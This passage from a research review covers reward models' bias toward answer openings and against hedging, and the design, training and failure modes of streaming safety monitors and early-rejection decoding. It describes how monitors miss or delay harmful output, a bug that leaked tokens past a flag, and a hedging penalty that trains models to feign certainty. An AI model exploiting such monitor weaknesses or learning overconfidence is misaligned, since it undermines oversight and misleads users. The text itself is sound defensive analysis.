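They also used shortened pairs for *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They compared the model's answers with those of a fixed rival model, correcting for length. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct won 21.5% of comparisons before this training, 24.9% after training on full answers and 25.2% after training on first halves. Training on only the first quarter brought no benefit, with a win rate of 21.1%.

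Qi, Qiu and colleagues call this pattern *shallow preference signals*, meaning that the differences between preferred and rejected answers are concentrated near the start. They warn that training on openings may improve test scores while moving models further from what people value.

### Do good answers start well, or do judges overrate openings?

An answer's opening could help predict raters' preferences for two reasons. Good answers may usually start well, because a model that understands the request tends to show it from the first sentence, and a good start may lead to a better ending. Raters may also form an impression early and give too little weight to the rest.

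The results with SHP show that the pattern isn't limited to text from language models. They do not rule out the second explanation, because people also read from the beginning. Length may also play a part, because cutting both answers to the same fraction leaves the longer one longer, and a preference for long answers would still favor it.

A better test changes only the opening of an answer. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues did this with five reward models in *One Bias After Another* (2026), adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to short answers. They argue that a good judge should rank a direct correct answer first, then a hedged correct one, then a hedged wrong one, and a direct wrong one last.

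All five reward models scored direct wrong answers higher than hedged wrong ones. When the correct answer contained the hedge, their accuracy at picking it fell by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues then measured the average difference between a reward model's activations for hedged and direct answers, and removed that component. Removing this general bias against hedging revealed a useful distinction. Each reward model now tended to prefer direct answers on questions where it could identify the correct answer, and hedged answers where it could not.

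Older AI judges were also biased against hedged answers. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested general-purpose models that were given the correct answer when grading. Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of GPT-4's correct answers, but only 47.8% after the researchers added hedges. The larger Llama-3-70B's acceptance rate fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges graded on correctness and did not penalize hedges.

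AI judges therefore overreact to at least one kind of opening. This can't explain all of the shallow preference signal, because most answers differ in more than a hedge. Nobody has measured how much of the signal comes from each cause. The human judges in the 2024 study were also checking facts, and people who are instead choosing the answer they like better may be less forgiving of hedging.

### "It is Rome"

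Even a neutral preamble can lower a score. Nikulkov trained a temporally coherent reward model to forecast its own final score at every token, then had it judge several answers to "What is the capital of Italy?" "Rome" got the highest final score. The score for "It is Rome" fell during "It is" and rose sharply at "Rome", but ended lower than for "Rome" alone.

Nikulkov attributes the fall to a preference for direct answers without filler. That preference accounts for the lower final score, which a forecast should reflect as soon as the filler appears, but not for the part of the fall that the score later recovers. An ideal forecast can rise sharply at "Rome" only if a worse continuation was a real possibility.

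A capable model would almost always write "Rome" after "It is", so the score should hardly change when the word appears. The reward model may predict more mistakes because half of the answers in its training data were rejected.

The score also dropped when an answer that began with "Rome" continued "also known as The Eternal City", then partly recovered once the addition turned out to be true. The false addition "also known as The City of Love" lowered the score.

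These dips don't mean early scores are generally too harsh. In Nikulkov's wider tests, high early scores tended to rise by the end of the answer and low ones to fall, so the forecasts were too cautious in both directions. But a program that compared "It is" with "Rome" after two tokens would drop an answer that was one word away from being right. Waiting for the end of the sentence would avoid this.

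### What a penalty for hedging teaches

When developers train a language model on scores from a judge that penalizes hedging, the model has an incentive to stop hedging. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one earns 0, and any hedge loses 0.2. If the chance of being right is *p*, a direct answer earns *p* on average and a hedged one earns *p* − 0.2, so hedging lowers the average score however unsure the model is. The model learns to sound certain without becoming more accurate, and readers lose the weak evidence that its hedges used to provide. It may also drop needed caveats if the judge treats them as hedges.

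The ranking that Fein and colleagues propose has a different effect. Let the four kinds of answer earn these points:

| Answer | Points |
|---|---|
| Right and direct | 1 |
| Right and hedged | 0.8 |
| Wrong and hedged | 0.2 |
| Wrong and direct | 0 |

A hedged answer now earns 0.2 + 0.6*p* on average, which is more than *p* whenever *p* is below 0.5. The model does best by hedging when it is more likely to be wrong than right. Habitual hedging loses points on easy questions, so this scheme discourages it too.

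*Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) applies similar reasoning to answers of "I don't know". A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ, so answering scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above λ/(1 + λ). That threshold is 50% when λ is 1 and about 99% when λ is 100. When there is no penalty for wrong answers, the model should always guess.

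These schemes need a way to check the answer. Where a judge can't do that reliably, a model may hedge everything to avoid being caught in an error. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, guards against this by penalizing hedges only above a limit. The limit depends on the description's length, and each hedge beyond it cuts the reward by about 10%. Five extra hedges reduce the reward to 61% of its original value.

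## Stopping harmful answers while they are being written

*Streaming moderation* means checking an answer for harm while the model is writing it and the user is reading it. A safety monitor that misjudges an opening can cut off a good answer or leave dangerous instructions on the screen. These errors are more serious than a reward model underrating "It is", which may leave the user with a slightly worse answer.

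### Three things a monitor can look for

A monitor can look for harm that has already appeared, estimate whether harm is likely to follow, or predict whether the finished answer will count as harmful. Suppose a model has written "Sure, here is how to get into the account", and it refuses at once in 60% of continuations and gives working steps in the other 40%. The table follows two of those continuations. In one, the model refuses at once. In the other, it gives three working steps before refusing, and the answer counts as harmful because the user has seen the steps.

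| Answer | Text so far | Has harm appeared? | Chance that harm follows | Will the finished answer count as harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses at once | Opening | No | 40% | No |
| Refuses at once | Opening, refusal | No | Near 0 | No |
| Gives steps, then refuses | Opening | No | 40% | Yes |
| Gives steps, then refuses | Opening, steps | Yes | Depends on the model | Yes |
| Gives steps, then refuses | Opening, steps, refusal | Yes | Near 0 | Yes |

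Both answers open with the same text, so after the opening the monitor can't get the last column right for both. Its best prediction is 40%, which is also the chance that harm follows. Until harm appears, forecasting harm and predicting the final label are therefore the same task. They differ once the steps have been written, because further harm is unlikely after the late refusal, but the answer still counts as harmful.

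The training labels determine what a monitor detects. Developers may mark the place where harm begins, average over several sampled endings, or copy the finished answer's label to every token.

### Copying the final label to every token

Anthropic's first published design gives each partial answer the label of the complete answer. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, trained one classifier to read the user's request and another to read the answer as it appears. Language models wrote the training examples, following a list of permitted and forbidden topics that centres on weapons of mass destruction. After each token, the answer classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful, and the software stops the answer if that probability passes a threshold.

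The training loss for an answer of T tokens is

L = λ × L_text + Σ BCE(y, pₜ), summed over t = 1 to T

Here y is 1 if the complete answer is harmful and 0 if not, pₜ is the classifier's probability of harm after token t, and BCE is the cross-entropy loss that process reward models also use for step labels. L_text is the next-token prediction loss, which stabilizes training, and λ sets its weight. Every token in a harmful answer is therefore labeled 1, even a harmless first word.

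There are two ways to obtain pₜ from the classifier's raw score zₜ. The direct way is σ(zₜ), which uses only the current score. The other is the *cumulative maximum*, the highest probability so far:

pₜ = max σ(zₛ), over all s ≤ t

The cumulative maximum matches how the system works in use. If the probability passes the threshold at token 20, the answer ends there, even if the probability would have fallen again by token 40. With the cumulative maximum, even a brief false alarm adds heavily to the training loss. Suppose a harmless answer of 100 tokens has a probability of 0.05 throughout, except for a spike of 0.8 at the tenth token. With direct probabilities, the summed loss is about 7, of which the spike contributes 1.6. With the cumulative maximum, the probability stays at 0.8 from the tenth token onwards, and the loss is about 147.

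Training on the cumulative maximum can be unstable because only the highest-scoring token receives a training signal. Sharma and colleagues start with direct probabilities and shift gradually to it, completing the change three quarters of the way through training.

The researchers also tested whether the system stopped answers early enough. It blocked 96.7% of about 10,000 attempts to obtain forbidden information about chemical weapons. They cut each answer that the answer classifier had stopped at the point where the probability first passed the threshold, leaving the text a user would have seen. A language model then compared these fragments with the answers of a model that had no safety training. It judged 117 of the fragments harmful, so the system stopped too late in 1.17% of attempts.

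That percentage probably understates how often the answer classifier is late, because the 10,000 attempts include those that the request classifier blocked before there was any answer to stop. The result also depends on how much harmful detail the judging model tolerated in a fragment.

Even a good classifier can't stop a harmful answer in time if the software is slow to act on its flags. During an earlier trial, a programming error let testers receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, and one tester's apparent success depended on this error.

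False stops were a serious problem at first. The prototype in that trial refused about 44% of ordinary traffic to Claude. In a sample of 5,000 conversations, the later version raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations.

### Harmless openings that good and bad answers share

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes Anthropic's next design, explains why copying the final label causes trouble when a harmful answer and a harmless one begin with the same words. The shared opening is labelled 1 in the harmful answer and 0 in the harmless one. If the two answers are equally common, the loss is smallest when the classifier predicts the average label, 0.5, so it learns to rate a harmless opening as half harmful.

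A forecast of 0.5 is exactly right for the training data but too high for ordinary users, because training sets contain a far larger share of harmful answers than real traffic does. If only one in 10,000 real answers with that opening turns harmful, the forecast should be 0.0001.

Cunningham and colleagues change the loss so that the classifier can call the shared opening harmless without a penalty. Their classifier is a linear probe on the activations of the model that is writing the answer, and zₜ is now the probe's score. They first average the score over the latest M tokens, with M = 16:

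z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M, where m = M

One odd token can then no longer trigger an alarm by itself. They also weight each position's loss by how harmful the probe thinks the text is:

L = Σ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), where wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σ exp(z̄ₛ/τ)

The sum in the denominator covers all scored positions, so the weights add up to 1. The temperature τ, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the highest scores.

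Suppose, for example, that an answer has only two scored positions, an opening and a later passage. The probe scores the opening −4, which corresponds to a 2% probability of harm, and the later passage +4, which corresponds to 98%.

| Answer | Unweighted average loss | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, so only the low score on the opening disagrees with the label | 2.02 | 0.02 |
| Harmless, so the high score on the later passage is a false alarm | 2.02 | 4.02 |

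The unweighted loss treats the two cases alike, whereas the weighted loss almost ignores the low score on a harmless opening and penalizes the false alarm at nearly full strength. In effect, this trains the probe to detect harm that has already appeared, using only labels for complete answers, so nobody has to mark where the harm begins.

For the email answer, such a probe should not trigger at "Sure, here is how to get into the account", so the answer can continue to the refusal. If working steps follow instead, the probe will trigger a little later than a good forecaster could, and averaging adds to the delay. When the raw score jumps from −4 to +4, the 16-token average rises above zero only at the ninth harmful token. In use, the system replaces this average with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight and takes less compute.

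Using both changes together worked better than using either alone, and better than the cumulative maximum or the earlier blend. Cunningham and colleagues measured this on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to get past the safeguards. They counted an attempt as blocked if the classifier raised an alarm at any point, even after the last harmful step. They acknowledge that this may understate how many attempts succeed.

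In the final system, the probe monitors every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. A weighted average of the two scores determines which exchanges to flag. In a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, ending on January 1, 2026, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges and the system flagged 0.05%, which would have been refused. Some of those flags were presumably correct, so 0.05% is an upper limit on the rate of false stops.

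Cunningham and colleagues compare this with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but the earlier figure comes from different classifiers, a different list of forbidden topics and a small sample. Their rebuilt version of the older design refused 0.073% of traffic, which makes the improvement much smaller. Two intermediate designs without the probe refused even less, 0.038% and 0.036%, but they took about 40 and 8 times as much compute to run, and testers found serious weaknesses in them more often.

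### Marking where harm begins

Other monitors learn from labels on individual tokens. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) introduces Qwen3Guard-Stream, which classifies each new token as safe, unsafe or controversial and has a separate output for the user's request. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) describes the model's training labels. Everything before the first unsafe token counts as safe, and that token and everything after it count as unsafe or controversial. If the labels are right, the opening of the email answer is safe whatever follows, and three working steps stay unsafe even if a refusal follows.

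Checking every token needn't take much computation. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a monitor built on a small language model that reads from left to right, so one pass through an answer gives a verdict for every prefix. Its predecessor generated each verdict as text, which would be far too slow to repeat after every token. The written policy for *HaloGuard 2.0* also classifies a response that refuses first and then complies, the reverse of the email answer, as unsafe.

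Labelling tokens by hand is slow, so Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, automated it for their Streaming Content Monitor. A language model labelled each sentence in 29,000 answers as harmful or harmless. In the harmful sentences, a program then marked nouns, verbs and other content words as harmful and the remaining words as harmless. This method is crude because a harmful sentence can contain many harmless nouns, but the other two automatic methods they tried did worse when they checked the results.

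The monitor trains on three losses together:

L = α × L_token + (1 − α) × L_answer + β × L_consistency

L_token compares its verdicts with the word labels. L_answer concerns a second output, used only in training, that judges the complete answer. The consistency loss links the two:

L_consistency = −log(1 − a + a × m)

Here a is the predicted probability that the whole answer is harmful, and m is the highest probability of harm given to any single token. If a is 0.9 and m is 0.2, the loss is 1.27. If m rises to 0.9, the loss falls to 0.09. The loss therefore trains the monitor to treat a harmful answer as containing at least one harmful token. Li and colleagues intend this to bring some knowledge of complete answers into the judgement of each token.

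Training the monitor on unfinished text also matters. When Li and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter detector on complete answers, it passed 93% of the harmless answers it read whole. When it checked every prefix, it passed only 63% and would have stopped the rest. The Streaming Content Monitor of the same size passed 98%.

On average, the monitor stopped harmful answers after reading 18% of their tokens, which spares users most of a harmful answer. This average is little evidence of whether the monitor acts before the harm begins, because harm usually starts early in this dataset. The harmful answers average about 416 words, and a third of their words, spread fairly evenly, are labeled harmful. After 18% of a typical answer, or 75 words, some 25 harmful words would already have appeared.

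### Forecasting from sampled continuations

Kavumba and colleagues take the remaining approach with StreamGuard, which forecasts harm. They argue that marking the exact start of harm is costly, and that copying the answer's final label to every word wrongly marks words like "I" and "The" as unsafe whenever they open a harmful answer. In their example, the prefix "To build a bomb, first you must" contains nothing harmful yet, but it should get a high score because most continuations would be harmful.

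StreamGuard's labels come from sampled continuations, the method used to estimate the value of a reasoning step. For each prefix, four models from the Llama and Qwen families write four continuations each. Another model, acting as judge, scores the completed answers from 0 to 1 for harm, and the label is the average:

v = (1/16) × Σ judge(request, prefix + continuation)

StreamGuard learns to predict v with the cross-entropy loss. At the last token of an answer, the label is whether that answer was harmful. Since the judge reads the prefix as well as the continuation, a prefix that already contains three working steps should keep a high label even if every continuation refuses.

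If six in ten continuations of the email opening refuse at once and the rest give steps, the label should be about 0.4. Whether StreamGuard stops the answer there depends on its threshold.

The forecast also depends on which models write the continuations. A version trained only on continuations from Llama 3 8B caught 93.8% of harmful answers on time in a test described below, and one trained only on continuations from Qwen2.5 7B caught 85.9%. The mixture of four models avoids relying on any one of them, but its forecast may not fit the model that the monitor guards. No single forecast could suit both the original Llama model and the version that Qi and colleagues trained to refuse late, which recovered from the same harmful openings far more often.

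Kavumba and colleagues also tried the highest of the 16 scores as the label instead of the average. Like the hard labels for reasoning steps, this label can depend on a single continuation, so it marks many fairly safe openings as dangerous. Using the highest score raised timely alarms from 92.6% to 95.1%, but it also raised false alarms on a set of harmless answers from 4.5% to 6.8%. Using the lowest score reduced timely alarms to 82.5% and false alarms to 4.1%.

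### Releasing an answer piece by piece

Unless a monitor flags an answer before harm appears, the user may see some of the harmful text. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds back each sentence until the monitor has checked it. While the monitor checks one sentence, the model writes the next into a hidden buffer. If a sentence fails the check, the user never sees it.

Checking an answer as it is written adds little delay. Each check takes about 36 milliseconds and runs while the model writes the next piece, which takes about 62 milliseconds at 160 tokens a second. The user therefore waits only for the final check. If the model paused for every check, a typical answer with 16 pieces would take an extra 576 milliseconds.

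The software ends a piece at every comma as well as every full stop, so pieces are often shorter than a sentence and average about ten tokens. In the email answer, "Sure," is one piece and "here is how to get into the account." is the next. SentGuard can label a prefix safe, uncertain or unsafe, where *uncertain* means there are signs of risk but not enough evidence. It would probably label the answer uncertain after the second piece. Yu and colleagues mainly test a strict setting that treats uncertain as unsafe, which would stop the answer just before the refusal. A looser setting acts only on the unsafe label and would let the answer continue.

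Yu and colleagues cut harmful answers off at several points to train the monitor when to change its verdict. They labeled a prefix safe if it ended before the first harmful sentence and unsafe if it ended later. On one test set, adding these prefixes to the training data raised the share of harmful answers caught within two pieces from 61% to 89%.

### How false alarms add up

A monitor that checks an answer many times has many chances to stop it by mistake. If each check of a harmless answer raises a false alarm with probability p, and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks is

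1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check independently has a 0.1% chance of wrongly flagging a harmless answer, 30 checks will stop about 3% of harmless answers. Checking a medium-length answer at every token takes about 300 checks, which raises the share to about 26%. To keep false stops to 0.1% of answers that long, each check could raise a false alarm only about once in 300,000 times.

Yu and colleagues measured this effect by counting a safe answer as a false alarm if the monitor flagged it at any prefix. On their own test set, StreamSafe, three detectors designed for complete answers had F1 scores of 92 to 95 when run once on each answer. When run on every prefix, they flagged 45% to 59% of the safe answers at some point. The repeated checks are only part of the reason, because these detectors were also being used on unfinished text. Over five test sets, the average false-alarm rate was 7.4% for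 SentGuard and 9.3% for Qwen3Guard-Stream.

One way to reduce false alarms is to require two alarms in a row before stopping an answer. Kavumba and colleagues adopt this rule from Qwen3Guard-Stream for their tests on answers. With 30 independent checks and a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, stopping at a single alarm would cut off 3% of harmless answers, while requiring two in a row would cut off 0.003%.

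Real checks, however, are not independent. Neighbouring prefixes differ by a single token, so a phrase that causes one false alarm will often cause another. Suppose the overall rate is still 0.1%, but each false alarm has a 50% chance of repeating at the next token. The alarms now come in clusters, so only about 1.5% of answers have any, and about half of those have two in a row. Requiring two alarms in a row then only halves the share of answers stopped by mistake, to about 0.75%. It also delays correct stops by one token and misses harm that triggers just one alarm.

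The Streaming Content Monitor instead stops an answer once it has flagged k tokens as harmful, wherever they appear. As k rises from 1 to 10, precision (the share of stopped answers that are harmful) rises from about 0.84 to 0.98, while recall (the share of harmful answers that are stopped) falls from about 0.99 to 0.91. This rule is more likely to stop a long harmless answer by mistake than a rule that requires the flagged tokens to be consecutive. If each token in a harmless 1,000-token answer has an independent 0.1% chance of being flagged, the chance of at least two flags is 26%, but the chance of two in a row is only 0.1%.

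When comparing classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues adjusted each one's threshold until it refused 0.1% of a large set of real conversations, rather than setting a rate for each token. Measuring refusals over whole conversations accounts for the number of checks and how they depend on each other. A threshold chosen this way may still be too strict for a service whose answers are much longer.

### What the timing tests measure

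Kavumba and colleagues compared StreamGuard with Qwen3Guard-Stream on 813 answers in which annotators had marked the sentence where harm begins. They counted an alarm as on time if it came no later than the end of that sentence. These are the results for the versions with 8 billion parameters:

| Monitor | On time | Late | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamGuard | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| Qwen3Guard-Stream, strict setting | 89.9% | 2.2% | 7.9% |

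StreamGuard's lead of 2.7 points, or about 22 answers, comes from missing fewer harmful answers, not from raising the alarm sooner. Of the alarms each monitor raised, 97.4% of StreamGuard's and 97.6% of Qwen3Guard-Stream's were on time. Forecasting should bring earlier alarms, but this measure can't show them because an alarm at the third token counts the same as one at the end of the harmful sentence.

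All 813 answers are harmful, so the test can't measure false alarms. A program that halted every answer after two tokens would score 100% for stopping on time and miss nothing. Kavumba and colleagues measure false alarms separately, on harmless answers whose wording resembles that of unsafe requests, and the two monitors' rates are almost equal, at 4.5% and 4.6%. StreamGuard therefore didn't gain its lead by stopping everything. But the two tests use different answers, and neither shows whether a monitor can distinguish a harmful answer from a harmless one that begins the same way.

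In 91% of the 813 answers, the marked sentence is the first one, so a monitor could ignore everything after the first sentence and still do well. Harm begins later in only about 73 answers, too few to reveal a modest difference between monitors.

Yu and colleagues report that SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful answers within two pieces, averaged over five test sets. They count from the start of the answer, not the start of the harm, so an alarm at the second piece counts as a success even if the harm begins in the fifth and a misleading word caused the alarm. Their false-alarm rate is a partial check on this, because a monitor that often reacted to such words would also flag many safe answers.

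Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, tested whether monitors raise alarms too soon. They had people mark the first harmful token in 300 answers, then compared its position with where each monitor first raised an alarm. Qwen3Guard-Stream and the Streaming Content Monitor tended to raise the alarm before any harm had appeared, while the researchers' own monitor, NExT-Guard, tended to raise it near the marked token.

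NExT-Guard needs no token labels. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that separates a model's activations into many features, each of which often corresponds to a recognizable idea. Fang and colleagues record how strongly each feature responds to harmful and harmless examples and compute

s = (mean for harmful − mean for harmless) / (spread for harmful + spread for harmless)

The monitor uses only the features with the highest values of s, typically the top 32. At each new token, it multiplies the strength of each feature by its s, adds up the results and stops the answer if the total passes a threshold.

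Fang and colleagues attribute the rivals' early alarms to single words that sound dangerous. Some of their examples support this, but a good forecaster would also raise alarms early. All 300 answers turned harmful, so none of the early alarms was a false stop. The comparison also concerns the overall spread of positions, so a monitor could match it while being early on some answers and late on others.

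The finding is compatible with Qwen3Guard-Stream's 89.9% on-time rate, because Kavumba and colleagues count premature alarms as on time, while the other test treats them as faults.

Answers that start by agreeing to help and then refuse would help to distinguish foresight from oversensitivity. StreamSafe could contain some, since its 683 safe test answers come from a collection that includes refusals and cautious replies to harmful requests. But Yu and colleagues report one false-alarm rate for all safe answers and don't list late refusals separately. Their labelling rules allow for such answers. Once a prefix is labelled unsafe, later prefixes can't be labelled safe unless someone corrects the earlier label. An answer that gives working steps and then refuses therefore remains unsafe, while the email answer can be safe throughout if its opening wasn't labelled unsafe.

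A more direct test would use pairs of answers that share a request and a willing opening, after which one answer refuses and the other gives harmful steps. The models trained to refuse late could supply the refusals. A monitor that reads only the text must score both openings the same, so if it stops one answer there, it stops both. If it waits, researchers can measure how often it lets the refusal finish and how many harmful steps it lets through in the other answer. To estimate false stops in real use, they would also need to know how often the guarded model produces each kind of ending.

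## When to act on an unfinished answer

A program that drops one of eight attempts at a mathematics problem acts on a forecast, as does a monitor that cuts off the only answer a user will get, but a wrong forecast does much more harm in the second case. Suppose each attempt independently has a 30% chance of success, and the program can recognize a right answer once it is finished. At least one of the eight attempts then succeeds 94.2% of the time. Dropping one at random lowers this to 91.8%. If there is only one attempt, dropping it lowers the chance of success from 30% to zero.

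Many dropped attempts would have added nothing. *DeepPrune* (2025) reports that about 80% of parallel attempts reach identical final answers. On hard problems, though, so few attempts succeed that dropping some can greatly reduce the chance of getting a correct answer. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 64 attempts include at least one success 73% of the time, but dropping half of them at random lowers that to 48%.

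### Speculative rejection

The standard way to choose among attempts is *best-of-N*. A language model writes N complete answers, a reward model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to reduce the computation by dropping weak answers before they are finished.

Short texts take up little of a processor's memory, so the method starts with a very large number of answers, for example 5,000. When the memory is almost full, the reward model scores every unfinished answer, and the program stops a fixed fraction of them, those with the lowest scores. The others continue until the memory fills up again. The program finally returns the highest-scoring finished answer. Best-of-N needed 16 to 32 processors to match the scores this method reached on one, in about the same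 time.

In one example, a user asks how to hack into someone's bank account. An answer that begins "Never, ever do this" scores 2.92 partway through and 8.19 at the end. Another, which begins by describing how hackers usually proceed, scores 1.88 and then 0.50. If it had been known in advance that the best of 1,000 answers would score 2.92 after 256 tokens, the program could have halted every answer below that score and saved about 85.5% of the tokens without changing the result. In practice this score isn't known in advance, so any fraction the program drops may include the best answer. An answer that opens with "Sure, here is how" and then refuses would be at particular risk of being dropped.

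### Early rejection within a step

*Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling* (Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to searches in which a process reward model judges each step. Normally, the language model finishes every candidate for the next step before the judge scores them. With early rejection, the judge scores each candidate after its first 32, 64 or 128 tokens, and the language model finishes only the best ones, writing several continuations of each. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, this reduced computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9.

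The paper also gives a bound on the risk of losing the best candidate:

P(best candidate dropped) ≤ (N − 1) × exp(−Δ²/(4σ²))

Δ is the smallest gap between the best candidate's expected partial score and any other candidate's, and σ measures the noise. With 16 candidates, the risk is at most 0.2% when Δ is 6σ, but when Δ is 3σ the bound is above 1 and so is useless.

The proof assumes that the noise in different candidates is independent and has no unusually heavy tails. It also assumes that candidates with higher expected final scores have higher expected partial scores. This assumption excludes good answers that start badly. If the best candidate starts with 17 × 4 = 58 and later corrects it, we should expect a low partial score, and the bound does not apply. Cheshmi and colleagues acknowledge that their method may reject the eventual best candidate in tasks such as programming with backtracking.

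They also state that the risk falls exponentially as the prefix gets longer, which requires Δ²/σ² to grow in proportion to the prefix's length. A process reward model's score is not a sum of independent token scores. If it were, the ratio would grow this way, because the gap Δ would grow with the number of tokens and the noise σ only with its square root.

The measured correlations are high, at about 0.78 after 32 tokens and over 0.9 after 64, but they compare part of a step with the whole step, not with the finished answer. Some steps may also have ended before the cut, which inflates the correlation as short answers do. The paper's simple model, in which the correlation is the square root of the share already written, would put the typical step at about 53 tokens, which is shorter than the 64-token cut.

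Accuracy did not always survive the savings. These are results on SAT-MATH, a set of questions from a college admission test, with a judge trained on the *Math-Shepherd* labels:

| Writing model | Candidates | No early rejection | After 32 tokens | After 64 tokens | After 128 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 4 | 37.1% | 30.8% | 32.6% | 34.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 64 | 43.1% | 42.1% | 42.8% | 40.6% |
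| Qwen2.5-3B | 4 | 37.9% | 41.5% | 45.7% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64 | 51.4% | 50.2% | 53.5% | 56.8% |

With four candidates and a cut after 32 tokens, the Llama model used less than a fifth of the computation but lost 6.3 points. Qwen mostly gained. The researchers attribute this to its long, exploratory solutions, since dropping the weak ones made room for new ones.

Other early signals are similarly uneven. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) uses the model's internal activity during the first reasoning steps to decide which attempts to drop. In its preliminary experiments, this activity was informative about correctness. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026) compared four types of signal, each time keeping half of the attempts. Some did better than keeping every attempt, but most were inconsistent. One type helped a 1.5-billion-parameter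 model on the 2024 AIME competition but hurt it on the 2025 one. Only the paper's own learned signal helped in nearly all the tests.

### From correlation to lost answers

A correlation can be turned into an error rate. Take two attempts at the same question, and let *d* be the gap between their partial scores and *D* the gap between their final scores. If partial and final scores together follow a bell curve with correlation ρ, so do the gaps. Scaled to the same spread, they satisfy

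D = ρ × d + √(1 − ρ²) × e

where *e* is noise independent of *d*. Plotted as a point, (d, e) is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The two gaps have opposite signs in a share arccos(ρ)/π of those directions. The attempt that is ahead now therefore also wins at the end with probability

1 − arccos(ρ)/π = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

For three of the correlations measured for reward models, this gives:

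| Correlation | Leader also wins | Leader is overtaken |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.81 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.97 | 92% | 8% |

The measurements mixed different prompts, so the real error rates for attempts at one question are probably higher.

Dropping the lower half of a large group is less likely to discard the best attempt than choosing between two attempts. Among 16 attempts, the one that would have finished best falls in the lower half about 16% of the time if the correlation between early and final scores is 0.51, and 3% of the time if it is 0.81. Even when the best attempt is dropped, the next best may be nearly as good.

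The errors fall mainly on good answers that start badly, although the formula treats them as random. In the earlier example of three openings, 720 of 1,000 answers ended well. Keeping only the answers with direct openings removes 220 of the bad ones and raises the success rate from 72% to 90%. It also discards 180 good answers, all of which began hesitantly or in a muddle. This is sensible if the user needs only one good answer and plenty remain.

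Dropping low-scoring attempts early fails when nearly all the good answers start badly. Suppose 90% of attempts at the average speed question start briskly and reach the wrong answer, 45, while 10% start with doubts about the obvious method and reach the right answer, 40. A set of 16 attempts will include at least one right answer 81% of the time. But if the judge scores brisk openings higher and the program drops the lower half, the program loses every right attempt unless more than eight of the 16 are right, which almost never happens. Generating more attempts doesn't help much, because the judge makes the same mistake on all of them. A developer can detect the problem by finishing a random sample of rejected attempts and counting how many end well.

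### A rule for stopping the only answer

When the user will get only one answer, a monitor has to weigh the expected harm of continuing against the cost of a false stop. Let *p* be the chance that the rest of the answer does harm, *H* the size of that harm, and *B* the benefit the user loses if the monitor stops an answer that would have ended well. Continuing costs *pH* on average, and stopping costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Stopping is therefore better when

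p > B / (B + H)

The threshold for stopping is 50% if the harm is as bad as a false stop, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. This assumes that a harmful answer has no legitimate use and that stopping prevents all the remaining harm. Testing the monitor can't settle how many lost answers are as bad as one harmful answer, so somebody also has to decide that.

*H* covers only the harm still to come. If a user has already read three working steps for getting into an email account and the model has begun to refuse, *p* is close to zero, so the monitor should let the refusal finish.

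The threshold for stopping is higher when harm can be undone. If later text or some other remedy undoes a share *u* of the harm, the effective harm is (1 − *u*)*H*. With *B* = 1 and *H* = 99, the threshold is 1% if the harm is irreversible and about 9% if 90% of it is reversible. If all of the harm is reversible, stopping is never worthwhile. The harm from the wrong product in the chairs answer is almost fully reversible.

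### The value of waiting

The rule so far allows only two choices, stopping now or letting the whole answer through, but a monitor can also wait for another sentence. Suppose again that, after the email answer opens with "Sure, here is how to get into the account", the model refuses at once in 60% of continuations and gives working steps in 40%. If a false stop counts as a loss of 1 and letting the full set of steps through counts as a loss of 4, the threshold is 20%, so a monitor with only the first two choices should stop. Its average loss is 0.6 if it stops and 1.6 if it continues.

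But the next sentence will be either a refusal or the first working step. If the monitor waits, it can let the refusal through and halt the steps after the first one. Waiting therefore costs only 0.4 × *h*, where *h* is the harm done by that one sentence. If the first step alone is of little use, with *h* = 0.5, waiting costs 0.2 and is the best choice. If the first sentence gives away everything, *h* is 4, waiting costs 1.6, and the monitor should stop now. When the next sentence will settle the matter, stopping immediately is better than waiting only if

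p > B / (B + h)

With *h* = 0.5, this threshold is 67%, compared with 20% when the monitor couldn't wait.

Waiting doesn't change the forecast on average, as the martingale property requires. The gain comes from being able to act differently in each case. In a longer answer, the same choice returns after every sentence, and the lowest expected cost *C* is

C = min{ (1 − p)B, E[h + C′] }

where *C′* is the lowest expected cost after the next sentence and E averages over what that sentence might be. At the end of the answer the remaining cost is zero, so in principle one can work backwards from there.

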